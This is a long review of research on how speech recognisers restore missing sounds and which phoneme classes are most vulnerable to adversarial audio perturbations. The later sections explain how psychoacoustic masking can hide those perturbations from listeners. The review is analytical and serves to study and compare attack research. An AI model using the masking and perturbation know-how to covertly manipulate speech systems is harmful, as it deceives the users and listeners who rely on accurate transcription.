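Overall, wav2vec 2.0 restored missing sounds better than Whisper, possibly because it was trained on 60,000 hours of speech partly by identifying hidden stretches, which is close to the task in the experiment. It also did better on real words than on invented ones. The sounds next to the gap were nearly the same in both, so the model probably drew on the earlier syllables and its knowledge of words. Whisper's encoder showed no such advantage for real words. Whisper may use knowledge of words mainly in its decoder,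 which the researchers did not probe. They also did not check whether either model transcribed the words correctly.

Some of the apparent restoration may be a default guess of /n/. When noise replaced the sound, 29 of the 38 correct identifications were of /n/, including all ten of Whisper's. After the wide silence, the probes identified all 34 cases of /n/ from Whisper's vectors, but they also answered /n/ for 19 of the 86 other sounds. Gessinger and colleagues point out that /n/ is the most common consonant in conversational English and is also very common in TIMIT, on which they trained the probes. The bias could therefore come from the models or from the probes.

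### Why the models do worse with noise than with silence

Listeners can restore a missing sound when noise replaces it but not when silence does, whereas silence harmed the models' recognition less than noise did. When noise replaced the target, 74% of the errors for wav2vec 2.0 and 56% of those for Whisper were fricatives. Gessinger and colleagues suggest that the models tend to treat the noise as a speech sound, while people hear it as something covering the speech. They can't firmly explain why silence preserved more information.

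The human and model experiments are only loosely comparable. The human experiments measure whether a word sounds intact, and a listener who notices a silent gap in "taxonomy" may still know which sound is missing. The probes measure whether the model's vectors contain information about that sound, not anything like a listener's impression of hearing it. Asking listeners to name the missing consonant in all five versions would allow a closer comparison.

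All four target sounds are sonorants, so the study cannot show whether obstruents are easier or harder to restore. Extending it to obstruents would make the results hard to interpret, because a model that classifies any burst of noise as a fricative would appear to restore an /f/ replaced by noise, even if it had recovered nothing. A silent gap would favour stops in the same way, because silence is already part of a stop. Samuel's finding that people restore fricatives best may similarly reflect, in part, how well a hiss blends into noise.

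The version with added noise is less affected by this problem, because the original sound is still present and every target has the same local SNR. Even so, results differed between sonorants. For wav2vec 2.0, all three probes were right for 30 of 34 cases of /n/ but only 13 of 26 cases of /m/. For Whisper, the figures were 34 of 34 and 24 of 26. Because results can vary this much within one class, a fair test of recognisers would need several speakers and many obstruents and sonorants, each with noise scaled to its own strength.

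## Adversarial experiments that compare classes of sounds

The listening experiments measured how well each sound withstands ordinary noise, while adversarial experiments can show which sounds models misrecognize after the smallest deliberate changes. A 2019 study found that vowels were the most sensitive class, but a 2025 study describes fricatives, affricates and some contrasts between stops as unstable, and vowel-rich phrases as robust. The two studies measured different things, and the length of the sounds or phrases may account for much of both results.

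### Removing the weakest parts of one sound

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) used recordings of 24 TIMIT speakers, three men and three women from each of four dialect regions. Each speaker read ten sentences, for a total of 240 recordings and about 7,600 phonemes. The researchers altered one phoneme at a time, left the rest of the sentence unchanged and sent the recording to a speech recogniser. They tested recognisers of the time, including two Google services, Facebook's Wit and several open systems. The experiment was black-box, meaning the researchers could only submit recordings and read the transcripts.

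They split the sound into components, discarded the weakest and recombined the rest without adding anything. They searched for the smallest loss that changed the transcript. They used two methods to split the sound. A Fourier transform describes any sound as a sum of steady tones at fixed frequencies. Singular spectrum analysis (SSA) derives its components from the recording itself, so one component can contain several frequencies.

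With the Fourier method, altering a vowel changed the transcript more often than altering other phonemes, and a smaller loss was enough to change it. Abdullah and colleagues report this pattern for every recogniser they tested. For SSA, they conclude that all phonemes are equally vulnerable. A later version of the paper omits the vowel finding from the summary but keeps it in the results.

Altering a single obstruent could also cause serious transcription errors. On Wit, altering only the /g/ of "greasy" changed the transcription of the whole "dark suit" sentence to "nope". On Google's standard service, altering the /t/ of "temper" changed "the emperor had a mean temper" to "syempre Hanuman Temple".

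The later version has charts for Google's standard service and for Wit that rank about 50 sounds by how much had to be removed before the transcript changed. These rankings allow a finer comparison than the researchers made, which is to count how often the vowel needed less removed across all possible pairs of one vowel and one obstruent. If the two classes were equally sensitive, this would be true of about 50% of the pairs. Nasals and semivowels can be compared with obstruents in the same way.

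| Pairs in which the sonorant needed the smaller loss | Fourier, Google | Fourier, Wit | SSA, Google | SSA, Wit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel against obstruent | 81% | 86% | 94% | 69% |
| Nasal or semivowel against obstruent | 50% | 68% | 100% | 77% |

These counts cover 20 vowel labels, 15 or 16 obstruents and seven nasals and semivowels. They leave out /h/, flaps and consonants that form their own syllables, such as the last sound of "button".

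The Fourier columns confirm that vowels were more sensitive than obstruents. On Google, however, nasals and semivowels were no more sensitive than obstruents, so the divide there was between vowels and consonants, not sonorants and obstruents.

The SSA ranking for Google is more surprising because it shows the cleanest split between sonorants and obstruents in the experiment, even though Abdullah and colleagues saw no consistent pattern with this method. All seven nasals and semivowels, and 18 of the 20 vowels, rank ahead of the first obstruent. On Wit, the SSA ranking is more mixed, and the 69% for vowels is only about two standard errors above chance.

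A ranking does not show how large the differences are. The losses under SSA may have been nearly equal for all sounds, in which case "equally vulnerable" is a fair description. The ranking is also unreliable for rare sounds. Every TIMIT speaker read the same two dialect sentences, which make up a fifth of the recordings, so the result for a rare sound may come largely from one word.

### Why vowels came out as the most sensitive

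Abdullah and colleagues suggest that recognisers learn vowels too rigidly, because vowels are the most common phonemes in English and have highly structured formants. If commonness were the cause, common sounds should be more sensitive than rare ones, but Google's Fourier ranking looks more like the reverse. The vowels of "boy" and "book" are rare but among the most sensitive sounds. The vowel of "she" is very common but ranks 16th of the 20 vowels, and the short second vowel of "roses" ranks 19th. The consonants /n/ and /t/ are among the most common sounds in English, and both are in the less sensitive half.

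Formant structure is a better candidate explanation, but nasals and semivowels also have formants, so they should be sensitive too. The SSA rankings fit this prediction, whereas the Fourier ranking for Google does not.

The researchers suggest that the two methods gave different results because recognisers often use a Fourier transform to compute their input features, so removing Fourier components alters those features directly. This could explain why the Fourier method generally needed a smaller loss than SSA. It does not explain why vowels would be affected more than fricatives, because a recogniser computes the spectrum of both in the same way.

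Another possibility is that one removal rule does different things to different sounds. Abdullah and colleagues report the average size of the change over all sounds but not for each class, so a calculation with idealised sounds has to stand in. Suppose the rule discards the weaker half of a sound's Fourier components. A fricative resembles random noise, in which the power of the components follows an exponential distribution. The weaker half then holds this share of the total power:

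1 − ½ · (1 + ln 2) ≈ 0.15

Removing the weaker half of the fricative's components takes away 15% of its power. A vowel has most of its power in a few strong harmonics, so the weaker half of its components might hold only 0.1%. If the vowel is 20 dB stronger, with a power of 100 to the fricative's 1, it loses 0.1 and the fricative loses 0.15. These losses are similar in absolute terms, but the fricative loses 150 times as large a share of its power. If vowels were more sensitive even under such a rule, the finding would be stronger than it looks.

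The result changes if the cut-off is set relative to the strongest component, as in one of Abdullah and colleagues' experiments, instead of by the number of components. In the vowel of "she", the second formant is much weaker than the first, so a high enough cut-off would erase it completely and leave something close to the vowel of "boot", which has a similar first formant. The same cut-off would weaken the hiss of an /s/ across its whole frequency range but leave its overall shape in place. Vowels would then be sensitive because the method removes the cue that identifies them. Neither calculation uses real speech, but together they show that the same removal rule affects a vowel and a fricative differently.

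Duration may matter even more. The experiments altered each whole phoneme, so they altered more of the recording when the phoneme was long. In the Fourier ranking for Wit, the most sensitive vowels are mostly long ones, such as those in "cow", "go", "day" and "bat", and the least sensitive include several short, unstressed ones. Among the obstruents, the long "sh" ranks near the most sensitive on both recognisers, while /b/ and /d/ rank near the least sensitive. The fricatives /s/ and /z/ fit this pattern less well, since they are fairly long but rank in the middle or lower.

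A simpler test in the same study also suggests that changing more of a phoneme is more likely to alter the transcript. The researchers replaced part or all of a phoneme with a constant value at the recording's peak level. Replacing 1% of the phoneme altered Google's transcript in 10% of cases, and replacing all of it did so in 43%.

The best evidence on duration comes from an experiment by Abdullah and colleagues, who removed a fixed share of the components in a 31-millisecond window, whichever phoneme it fell in, and compared the transcripts before and after. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 if two transcripts contain the same words equally often and 0 if they have no words in common. The average similarity ranged from 0.36 for Wit to 0.78 for Google's standard service. Within each recogniser, they found no relationship between similarity and phoneme type, yet they write in their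 conclusion that changes to phonemes such as vowels do significantly more harm to the words that follow.

The advantage of consonants disappeared when the altered stretch had a fixed length. This would be expected if duration had produced the advantage, but the outcome measure also changed, from whether the transcript differed at all to how much it differed.

The fixed window also covers a larger share of short sounds than of long ones. The researchers report an average phoneme length of 31 milliseconds in their data. However, TIMIT recordings last just under three seconds on average, so 7,600 phonemes in 240 recordings must average about 90 milliseconds, pauses included. A 31-millisecond window covers all of the /d/ burst in "dark" but less than a quarter of the vowel after it. If vowels were still affected as much as stops, they may be more sensitive per millisecond altered, but the experiment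 cannot establish whether they are.

### Whether listeners could still understand the speech

An alteration counts as adversarial only if people can still understand the recording. Abdullah and colleagues played a one-minute conversation, parts of which they had altered, over the telephone to 61 people, who wrote down what they heard. The average score was 0.98 for unaltered speech and 0.90 for altered speech (p = 0.024). The researchers had set their significance threshold at 0.01, so they reported no significant difference and concluded that the changes did not hinder comprehension.

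That conclusion is too strong. A p-value above the threshold means the test did not detect a difference by that standard, which is not evidence that the scores are equal. With the more common threshold of 0.05, the result would have counted as a significant loss. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the loss of roughly 1 to 15 percentage points. To show that altered speech is as clear as the original, the researchers would have had to set the largest acceptable loss in advance, say 3 points, and show that the whole interval lay below it.

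The test also used alterations to words and did not score classes of sound separately, so it cannot show whether a change to a vowel is easier to hear than an equally disruptive change to a fricative. Audibility could well differ between the two, since masking depends on the sound.

For comparison, the researchers added white noise to 100 recordings of single words. Google's speech recognition got 35% of them wrong, and their sound quality scored near the bottom of the scale on an automatic measure. The deliberate changes were therefore much more efficient than white noise, though they were audible.

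### Target phrases full of fricatives

The claim that obstruents are the unstable class comes from *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack* (Dar, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The researchers altered one recording from each of 109 English speakers until DeepSpeech, an older open recogniser, transcribed it as a phrase they had chosen. They used 16 target phrases. The experiment was white-box because the program that computed the changes had access to DeepSpeech's internal parameters.

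The researchers did not count phoneme errors. They wanted to know whether a speaker-recognition system would still match the altered recording to the original speaker. Such a system turns each recording into a vector and measures how similar two vectors are. The main result is the match rate, the share of altered recordings that the system still attributes to the right speaker when it is set to confuse different speakers only once in 1,000 comparisons. A second measure, d′, is the distance between the similarity scores for matching and non-matching speakers:

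d′ = (μₛ − μₒ) / √(½ · (σₛ² + σₒ²))

Here μₛ and σₛ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores for the same speaker, and μₒ and σₒ are those for other speakers. A lower d′ means the alterations made speakers harder to tell apart.

Dar and colleagues write that fricatives and affricates were disproportionately unstable, that contrasts between voiced and unvoiced stops became less distinct, and that vowel-rich phrases were robust. Their results for ten of the phrases are below, ordered by length (including spaces). ECAPA and ResNet are the two speaker-recognition models.

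| Target phrase | Characters | Speakers | Match rate, ECAPA | Match rate, ResNet | d′, ECAPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 3 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 9.68 |
| open the door | 13 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 9.11 |
| do go big bag dig | 17 | 109 | 100% | 100% | 8.44 |
| call emergency services | 23 | 109 | 97% | 98% | 5.59 |
| shhh she sees the sea fish | 26 | 109 | 99% | 100% | 7.46 |
| glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf | 34 | 95 | 84% | 96% | 4.75 |
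| pack my box with five dozen liquor jugs | 39 | 95 | 86% | 95% | 4.63 |
| the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog | 44 | 109 | 91% | 98% | 4.80 |
| just before twilight the wizard … | 108 | 81 | 44% | 72% | 3.07 |
| quantum driven flux engines … | 123 | 47 | 68% | 74% | 3.10 |

Length explains nearly all of the ordering. The rank correlation between the number of characters and ECAPA's d′ is −0.94. "Shhh she sees the sea fish" has more fricatives for its length than any other phrase in the table, and ECAPA matched all but one of the 109 speakers with it. ECAPA failed to match ten with the much longer sentence about the quick brown fox, which contains a broad mixture of sounds. Both models matched every speaker with "Do go big bag dig", a chain of voiced stops.

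The phrases classed as vowel-rich also don't have an especially high proportion of vowels. By the researchers' count, "open the door" has four vowels among 10 sounds. The fricative phrase has about five among 13, nearly the same proportion.

The best evidence that the sounds themselves have an effect comes from the phrase "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf", which Dar and colleagues describe as heavy in fricatives and affricates. ECAPA matched fewer speakers with this phrase than with the longer quick brown fox sentence. But the two have almost equal d′ values, and with ResNet the "glib jocks" phrase had the higher one (5.34 against 5.14). The two phrases also had different numbers of speakers.

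The researchers attempted all 16 phrases with every speaker, but the table includes only 47 speakers for the phrase about flux engines, one of the longest, presumably because the attempts with the others failed. If so, the results for long phrases describe only the recordings that were easiest to alter, which may differ from the rest.

A longer phrase probably affects speaker identity because it requires a larger change to the recording. Across the phrases, the signal-to-noise ratio fell from about 40 dB to about 15 dB, and the match rates fell with it. The study has no control with ordinary noise of the same strength, so it is hard to tell how much of the drop in match rates is specific to adversarial changes.

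Even with phrases of equal length, this design could not show which sounds are easy to disrupt. The fricatives in "shhh she sees the sea fish" are in DeepSpeech's transcript, not in what the speaker said, and the original recording might have contained hardly any. The experiment could instead show that some phrases are harder to impose on a recording than others. Dar and colleagues also describe vowels shifting towards the neutral middle position and consonants replacing one another, but they give no counts of either.

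Results for speaker identification do not necessarily apply to transcription. Abdullah and colleagues also tried their method on a Microsoft speaker identification service, which they trained on 20 TIMIT voices. In the Fourier ranking for this service, obstruents needed a smaller loss than vowels in about three-quarters of the pairs, the opposite of the result for transcripts. They nevertheless report that altering vowels succeeded more often. Even within one study, the weaker class depends on whether the task is transcription or speaker identification, and on whether the measure is the success rate or the size of the change.

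### Turning one phoneme into another

Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger (2022), in *Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems*, came closer to a direct comparison. Using English and German versions of DeepSpeech, they compared attacks that tried to change a single phoneme in a phrase into another of the same type, whether a simple vowel, a diphthong or a consonant. In English, for example, "can" became "con", and in German, *Frau* ("woman") became *frei* ("free").

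This design sensibly compares the effort needed to turn one vowel into another with the effort needed to turn one consonant into another. The sample was very small, with seven phrases for each type in each language, or 42 altogether. With groups this small, a study can reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations or more. The researchers recognised this and ran no significance test. They also give no separate figures for vowels and consonants. They conclude from this part only that the English system seemed easier to fool than the German one.

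Four larger experiments in the same study used 40 phrases each and replaced, lengthened, shortened or negated the original phrase. With the basic method, the German system was usually easier to fool. When the researchers also required the change to be hard to hear, neither system was consistently easier to fool. The German system was trained on about 160 hours of speech and the English one on about 1,000, and the German system's published word error rate was nearly twice as high (15.1% against 8.3%). A difference between the two systems may therefore come from their training rather than from the sounds of the languages.

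A larger version of the single-phoneme experiment would face two further difficulties. First, DeepSpeech outputs letters, so the target is a change in spelling. Markert and colleagues suspect that the looser match between English spelling and sound is one reason for the difference between the languages. Second, the search adjusts the whole recording, so a successful change from "can" to "con" may alter the /k/ and the /n/ as well as the vowel. To compare classes of sound, an experimenter would have to confine the adjustments to the sound being tested.

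### Noise the length of a phoneme, and shuffled phonemes

Some adversarial methods use phonemes as units without comparing one class with another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Phonemic Adversarial Attack against Audio Recognition in Real World*, computed a piece of noise about as long as a phoneme and repeated it throughout a recording. While computing the noise, they kept shifting it onto different sounds so that it would disrupt almost any speech. Its success is an average over all the sounds it covers, so the result could be the same whether the errors were mostly in vowels or mostly in stops.

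Dar and colleagues mention another phoneme-based method, *PhantomSound* (2023), which, according to its subtitle, injects very brief phonemes into speech. An injected /t/ might easily change a transcript because it resembles the start of another word, but this would not mean that a /t/ already in the recording is easy to disrupt.

An experiment in *Time Shuffle* (2026) is more relevant to the question of classes. Deng, Ye and colleagues ran it before designing their own adversarial method. They cut every phoneme into three or five pieces and shuffled the pieces, while keeping the phonemes in order. The table shows how many words three recognisers then got wrong.

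| Word error rate | wav2vec 2.0 | Conformer | CRDNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Phonemes shuffled in three pieces | 20% | 24% | 47% |
| Phonemes shuffled in five pieces | 20% | 30% | 59% |

Deng and colleagues describe the shuffled speech as unintelligible, yet wav2vec 2.0 still got about four in five words right. They conclude that recognisers rely mainly on cues shorter than a phoneme. If so, a perturbation could work without changing a whole sound, and a long vowel offers more places to interfere than a short burst. But the vowel also repeats the same cue more times, so length could make a sound either easier or harder to disrupt.

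Shuffling should also affect some obstruents far more than others. The hiss of an /s/ is much the same throughout, so its pieces are nearly interchangeable. A /t/ is a silence followed by a burst, and putting the burst first changes the sound. Diphthongs, such as the vowel of "boy", are sonorants that also depend on order. These error rates combine all the sounds, but counting errors separately for /s/, /t/ and the vowel of "boy" would test this prediction without any adversarial search.

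### Adversarial errors in newer recognisers

The comparisons by Abdullah, Dar, Markert and their colleagues all used recognisers from 2019 or earlier, but newer models are vulnerable too. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied perturbations computed while a person is still talking, using a language model's guess at the next words. The most effective setting raised the word error rate of a large wav2vec 2.0 model from about 2% to 35.6%.

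White noise of the same strength changed the error rate by no more than 0.2 points. This is evidence that sensitivity to adversarial perturbations differs from sensitivity to ordinary noise, so ranking sounds by one cannot replace ranking them by the other.

Xie and colleagues report their results by utterance length, dataset and recogniser, but not by phoneme. The way they set the strength of their perturbations would also complicate a comparison between classes. They held the signal-to-noise ratio at 20 dB, averaged over three seconds, so the local ratio would be much lower over a faint fricative than over a loud vowel. This difference alone might explain any higher error rate in fricatives.

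The results differed between recognisers, which may limit how far any ranking of sounds generalises. Perturbations computed for wav2vec 2.0 also worked on HuBERT, raising its word error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%. They had almost no effect on a small version of Whisper, whose error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its normal 4%. Three other kinds of perturbation had similarly little effect on Whisper.

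HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 both take the raw sound wave and use CTC, whereas Whisper takes a mel spectrum and has a decoder that can override a damaged sound. Xie and colleagues suggest that these differences, along with Whisper's much larger collection of transcribed training speech, explain why the perturbations affect Whisper less. A class of sounds that is weak in wav2vec 2.0 may therefore also be weak in HuBERT, but there is little reason to assume it is weak in Whisper. None of these perturbations was computed for Whisper, so the results do not show that it is immune.

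### How to make the results comparable

Disagreements between these studies cannot be resolved by averaging them, because they have no common measure. A shared experiment would start with the sounds in the original recording, as Abdullah and colleagues did, and confine each change to one sound. For each sound, the experimenter would search for the weakest perturbation δ that changes the transcript and express its strength relative to the sound x it falls on:

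sensitivity = 10 · log₁₀(Σ x² / Σ δ²)

Both sums cover only the altered stretch, so this is the local signal-to-noise ratio at which the transcript first changes. A sound with a value of 40 dB is more sensitive than one with a value of 20 dB. The experimenter should also report the absolute strength of δ, since the two measures may rank the sounds differently.

Experiments also need to account for duration, either by altering stretches of equal length in all the sounds or by altering whole sounds and estimating the effect of length with a regression. Using both methods would show whether the 2019 result for vowels came from their length. Stops would still be hard to compare with other sounds, because the sum for x is close to zero during a silent closure, so even a faint perturbation there has a very high relative strength. Scoring the closure and the burst separately would keep the closure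 from affecting the burst's score.

The experiment should measure errors in the altered sound. When Wit transcribed a whole sentence as "nope", the altered /g/ was only one of about 30 sounds that were lost. Counting any difference in the transcript confuses a sound's sensitivity with the recogniser's tendency to lose the rest of the sentence. A phone recogniser would make the two easy to separate. Repeating the experiment with a CTC model and with Whisper would show how much the neighbouring words protect each class of sounds.

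Every altered sound needs a control with random noise of the same strength in the same place. If the random noise causes the same error, the sound is fragile in general, and the error did not depend on the particular change the search found. If the search fails, the experimenter should record that the sound withstood changes up to a stated limit. Leaving such cases out, as Dar and colleagues seem to have done with the longest phrases in their study, removes the most resistant sounds from the results.

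The number of sounds required is manageable. If sensitivity had a standard deviation of 10 dB within each class, detecting a 2 dB difference between two classes would take about 400 sounds from each, or more if many came from the same speakers and words. Markert and colleagues had seven phrases of each type. The 7,600 phonemes that Abdullah and colleagues used would be enough to compare stops, fricatives, nasals, semivowels and vowels separately, though probably not affricates.

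## Why some speech sounds conceal added noise

Human hearing determines whether anyone notices a small change to the audio, even when the change alters a recogniser's transcript. People can hear a watch ticking in a quiet bedroom but not beside a boiling kettle. This effect is called masking, and it is measured by how much the level of a sound must rise before a listener can hear it. If a listener can just hear the watch at 10 dB in the bedroom but needs 30 dB beside the kettle, the kettle produces 20 dB of masking. Speech sounds also mask other sounds, so noise that nobody would hear under a loud vowel may be obvious in the silence a tenth of a second later.

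### Masking in frequency and in time

A sound masks best at frequencies close to its own. The inner ear works roughly like a row of overlapping filters, each passing a limited range of frequencies called a critical band. A strong sound makes a weak one in the same band hard to detect, but has less effect on other bands. *Transform Coding of Audio Signals Using Perceptual Noise Criteria* (Johnston, 1988), a paper on compressing music, lists 25 critical bands. The lowest are 100 Hz wide, while band 20 is 1,100 Hz wide, running from 5,300 to 6,400 Hz.

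Some masking spreads into neighbouring frequency bands, and when the sound is loud, it spreads further into higher frequencies than into lower ones. A loud low-frequency sound therefore hides some noise at higher frequencies, but a high-pitched hiss hides very little noise at lower ones.

Noise is also a better masker than a pure tone of the same strength. Johnston estimates that noise can hide a tone at least 5.5 dB weaker, but a tone in band i can hide only noise at least 14.5 + i dB weaker, which is 34.5 dB in band 20. A hiss already fluctuates at random, so a listener is less likely to notice a little added noise in it than in a steady tone.

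Neither estimate covers noise hidden in noise, which is the likeliest situation when a perturbation falls on a fricative. Simple arithmetic suggests that 5.5 dB is at least a reasonable guess. Adding unrelated noise 5.5 dB below a hiss raises the total level in the band by

10 · log₁₀(1 + 10^(−0.55)) ≈ 1.1 dB

which is close to the smallest change in loudness that people usually notice.

Masking also occurs just before and after a loud sound. The sound makes weaker ones harder to hear for about 20 milliseconds before it starts and roughly 100 milliseconds after it stops, though the effect fades quickly once it stops.

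### Computing a threshold for one frame

A masking threshold is an estimate of the strongest noise that could be added at each frequency without a listener hearing it. MP3 compression uses such thresholds to determine which details to discard, and a defence called DOMPTEUR uses them to remove inaudible parts of a recording before recognition. Johnston's method estimates the threshold for one 64-millisecond frame as follows.

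1. Compute the power spectrum and add up the power in each critical band i, which gives Bᵢ.
2. Allow for masking between bands by calculating Cᵢ = Σⱼ Sᵢⱼ · Bⱼ, where Sᵢⱼ is the contribution of band j to masking in band i.
3. Measure how flat the spectrum is, as 10 · log₁₀(geometric mean / arithmetic mean) of the power. A flat, noise-like spectrum gives 0 dB, and a spectrum with a few sharp peaks gives a large negative number.
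4. Divide the flatness by −60 to get the tonality α, with a maximum of 1. A noise-like frame has an α near 0 and a tone-like frame has an α near 1.
5. Calculate how far below the speech the noise must stay: Oᵢ = α · (14.5 + i) + (1 − α) · 5.5.
6. Subtract this offset to get the threshold, Tᵢ = 10 · log₁₀(Cᵢ) − Oᵢ, and correct for the energy that step 2 added.
7. Wherever the result is below the quietest sound a person can hear in silence, use that level instead.

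In the earlier recording, the vowel of "she" has its first formant at 540 Hz, which falls in band 6. Johnston gives a flatness of −20 to −30 dB for speech between 200 and 3,200 Hz. If the band has a level of 60 dB after step 2 and the flatness is −30 dB, α is 0.5, the offset is 13 dB and the threshold is 47 dB. An idealised hiss with the same level in band 20 has an α of 0, an offset of 5.5 dB and a threshold of 54.5 dB.

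At equal levels, the hiss can hide noise 7.5 dB stronger than the vowel can. But vowels are usually louder. If the vowel's band is more than 7.5 dB stronger than the hiss, the vowel hides stronger noise, although the hiss still hides more relative to its own strength.

The method probably underestimates how much noise a real /s/ can conceal. It calculates a single flatness for the whole frame, and the energy of an /s/ is concentrated at high frequencies, so its spectrum is uneven even though it contains no tone. If the upper half of the spectrum were 40 dB stronger than the lower half, and each half were flat, the flatness would be about −17 dB and the offset in band 20 would be almost 14 dB instead of 5.5 dB.

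The last step has a different weakness. Painter and Spanias (2000) point out in *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio* that designers of such methods do not know how loudly anyone will play the recording, so they usually assume that the smallest signal the system can produce will play at about the limit of hearing. A listener who turns up the volume may hear noise that the calculation treats as inaudible. This matters most in the silent parts of speech, where no other sound covers the noise.

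### Strong hisses, weak hisses, silences and vowels

The hiss of /s/ or "sh" is strong, irregular and concentrated at high frequencies, where the critical bands are wide, so it masks noise in that range well. It masks little noise at 500 Hz because masking spreads poorly to lower frequencies. A perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies would therefore still be partly audible during an /s/. A voiced /z/ also has some low-frequency energy from the vocal folds, so it should mask slightly more noise at low frequencies.

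Not all fricatives conceal added noise well. The /f/ of "fee" and the "th" of "thief" are as noise-like as /s/ but much weaker. If an /f/ is 20 dB weaker than an /s/ in some band, its masking threshold there is also about 20 dB lower.

Stops are even worse at concealing noise for most of their length. An unvoiced closure is nearly silent, so noise in it stands out. The preceding vowel masks some noise in the first few tens of milliseconds of the closure, and the burst masks a little of the noise just before it. The murmur in the closure of a /b/ masks noise only at low frequencies. The burst can mask noise over a wide range of frequencies, but only briefly. An affricate combines an exposed closure with a hiss that can mask noise well.

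A long frame can obscure this problem. If half of a 64-millisecond frame is vowel and half is closure, the frame has half the energy of a full frame of vowel, so its threshold is only about 3 dB lower. If noise stayed just under that threshold throughout the frame, the vowel would mask it, but it would be audible in much of the closure.

Vowels mask noise strongly near their formants and less well between them. In the vowel of "she", the two lowest formants are at 540 and 2,581 Hz, with eight critical bands between them. In the vowel of "had", they are at about 930 and 1,860 Hz, with only three bands between them. Masking from the first formant spreads upward in frequency and fills part of the gap in both vowels, but the vowel of "had" probably masks noise more evenly. Nasals should hide noise mainly at low frequencies, where their hum is strongest.

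### Hiding a change and responding to it

To conceal an adversarial perturbation, a sound must mask the change, and the recogniser must also respond to it. Let T be the strongest perturbation that a listener would miss during a sound, and P the weakest that changes the transcript, both in decibels relative to the sound. The margin is

M = T − P

and a hidden change is possible only if M is positive. As an invented example, suppose an /s/ hides perturbations up to 8 dB below its own level, but the transcript changes only when the perturbation is within 3 dB of it. The margin is −8 − (−3) = −5 dB, so any effective change is audible. A vowel might hide only what is 15 dB below its level, but if the transcript changes at 30 dB below, the margin is 15 dB. The better masker is then the worse place to hide a perturbation.

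The table compares the two properties. The masking entries are inferred from the acoustics of each sound, not measured. The sensitivity entries come from the experiments by Abdullah and colleagues, mainly those that removed Fourier components.

| Sound | Ability to hide noise (inferred) | Sensitivity of the transcript (measured, except where noted) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong sibilants: "see", "she" | Good at high frequencies, poor below | "sh" high for an obstruent, /s/ middling or lower |
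| Weak fricatives: "fee", "thief" | Poor | Lower than for vowels, as for obstruents generally |
| Stop closures | Very poor, except just after a louder sound | Unknown |
| Stop bursts | Brief, over a wide range | Low for /b/ and /d/ |
| Vowels | Good near formants, weaker between | Highest |
| Nasals | Good at low frequencies | Differed between recognisers |

The columns cannot be combined into a ranking of M, because Abdullah and colleagues removed parts of sounds instead of adding masked noise. Ranking the sounds by how much added noise affects a recogniser might give a different order.

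The hiss of an /s/ may be less useful to an attacker than its masking suggests. Because the mel scale is coarse at high frequencies, noise that fits under the hiss may barely affect a recogniser's input. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018) make a related point in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. The designer of an audio watermark can choose its frequencies freely, whereas an adversarial perturbation has to use the frequencies on which the recogniser was trained.

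A sound can be useful to an attacker even if the recogniser identifies it correctly. Most encoders use the surrounding speech, so noise under an /s/ could change how the recogniser classifies the next vowel. Measuring errors only in the altered sound would miss this.

No published experiment appears to have confined masked perturbations to obstruents and compared them with equally audible perturbations in sonorants. Dar and colleagues studied the phonetic pattern of adversarial changes but did not restrict the changes to one class of sounds. The claim that obstruents are the best place to hide a perturbation is therefore an inference from how they mask noise. The inference is reasonable for strong sibilants, but the acoustics of /f/ and stop closures are evidence against it.

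### Listening tests of masked perturbations

In a white-box attack on Kaldi, a widely used open speech recogniser, Schönherr and colleagues limited their perturbations using the hearing thresholds from MP3 compression. In a soundproof room, 22 non-native English speakers typed out what they heard. They got 12.59% of the words wrong in the original recordings and 12.61% in the altered ones, and none of them could make out the phrase that Kaldi transcribed.

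These results show that the speech remained intelligible, but listeners can clearly hear noise and still understand every word. In a second test, 27 listeners rated the sound quality of altered speech, music and birdsong from 0 to 100, with the original for comparison. They rated audio altered using the hearing thresholds higher than audio altered without them, but usually rated the original highest.

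Hiding the noise also made the attack less reliable. The word error rate, measured against the phrase Kaldi was supposed to produce, was about 2% without any thresholds, 36% when the perturbation could exceed them by up to 20 dB, and over 100% when it could not exceed them at all. Some attempts succeeded even under the strictest limit, but noise that listeners would miss was usually not enough to impose a chosen phrase, at least within the standard length of search. Causing just any error would presumably take less noise.

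Qin, Carlini and colleagues tested Lingvo, a neural recogniser with a decoder, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019). Lingvo transcribed all 1,000 altered recordings as the chosen sentences. The researchers then recruited 80 people online, removed three who failed simple checks, and asked different groups different questions.

| Question | Unaltered speech | With masking | Earlier method, without masking |
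|---|---|---|---|
| Does this recording contain any noise? (yes) | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Which of these two is the original? (correct) | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Are these two recordings identical? (yes) | 85% | 76% | 24% |

Masking made a large difference, but whether the altered speech counts as "imperceptible" depends on what listeners are asked. The gap between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant. When people could compare a recording with the original, they scored 66%, which is better than chance and would be expected if they heard the difference in about a third of the pairs and guessed in the rest. Someone who hears a recording once, without the original, is closer to the first situation.

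The 128-millisecond analysis window may have made some of the noise audible. Although the window gives more weight to its middle, one centred on a 65-millisecond closure between two equally loud vowels still contains about 7% of the energy of a window full of vowel. The resulting threshold would be only 11 or 12 dB lower than in the vowel, although the closure itself is nearly silent. The first vowel would mask some of the noise. Qin and colleagues did not report where in a sentence people heard noise, so their results cannot show whether it was audible in closures.

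Concealment largely failed when the perturbation also had to remain effective despite the echoes of a simulated room. Listeners then heard noise in 83% of the altered recordings, compared with 6% of the clean ones.

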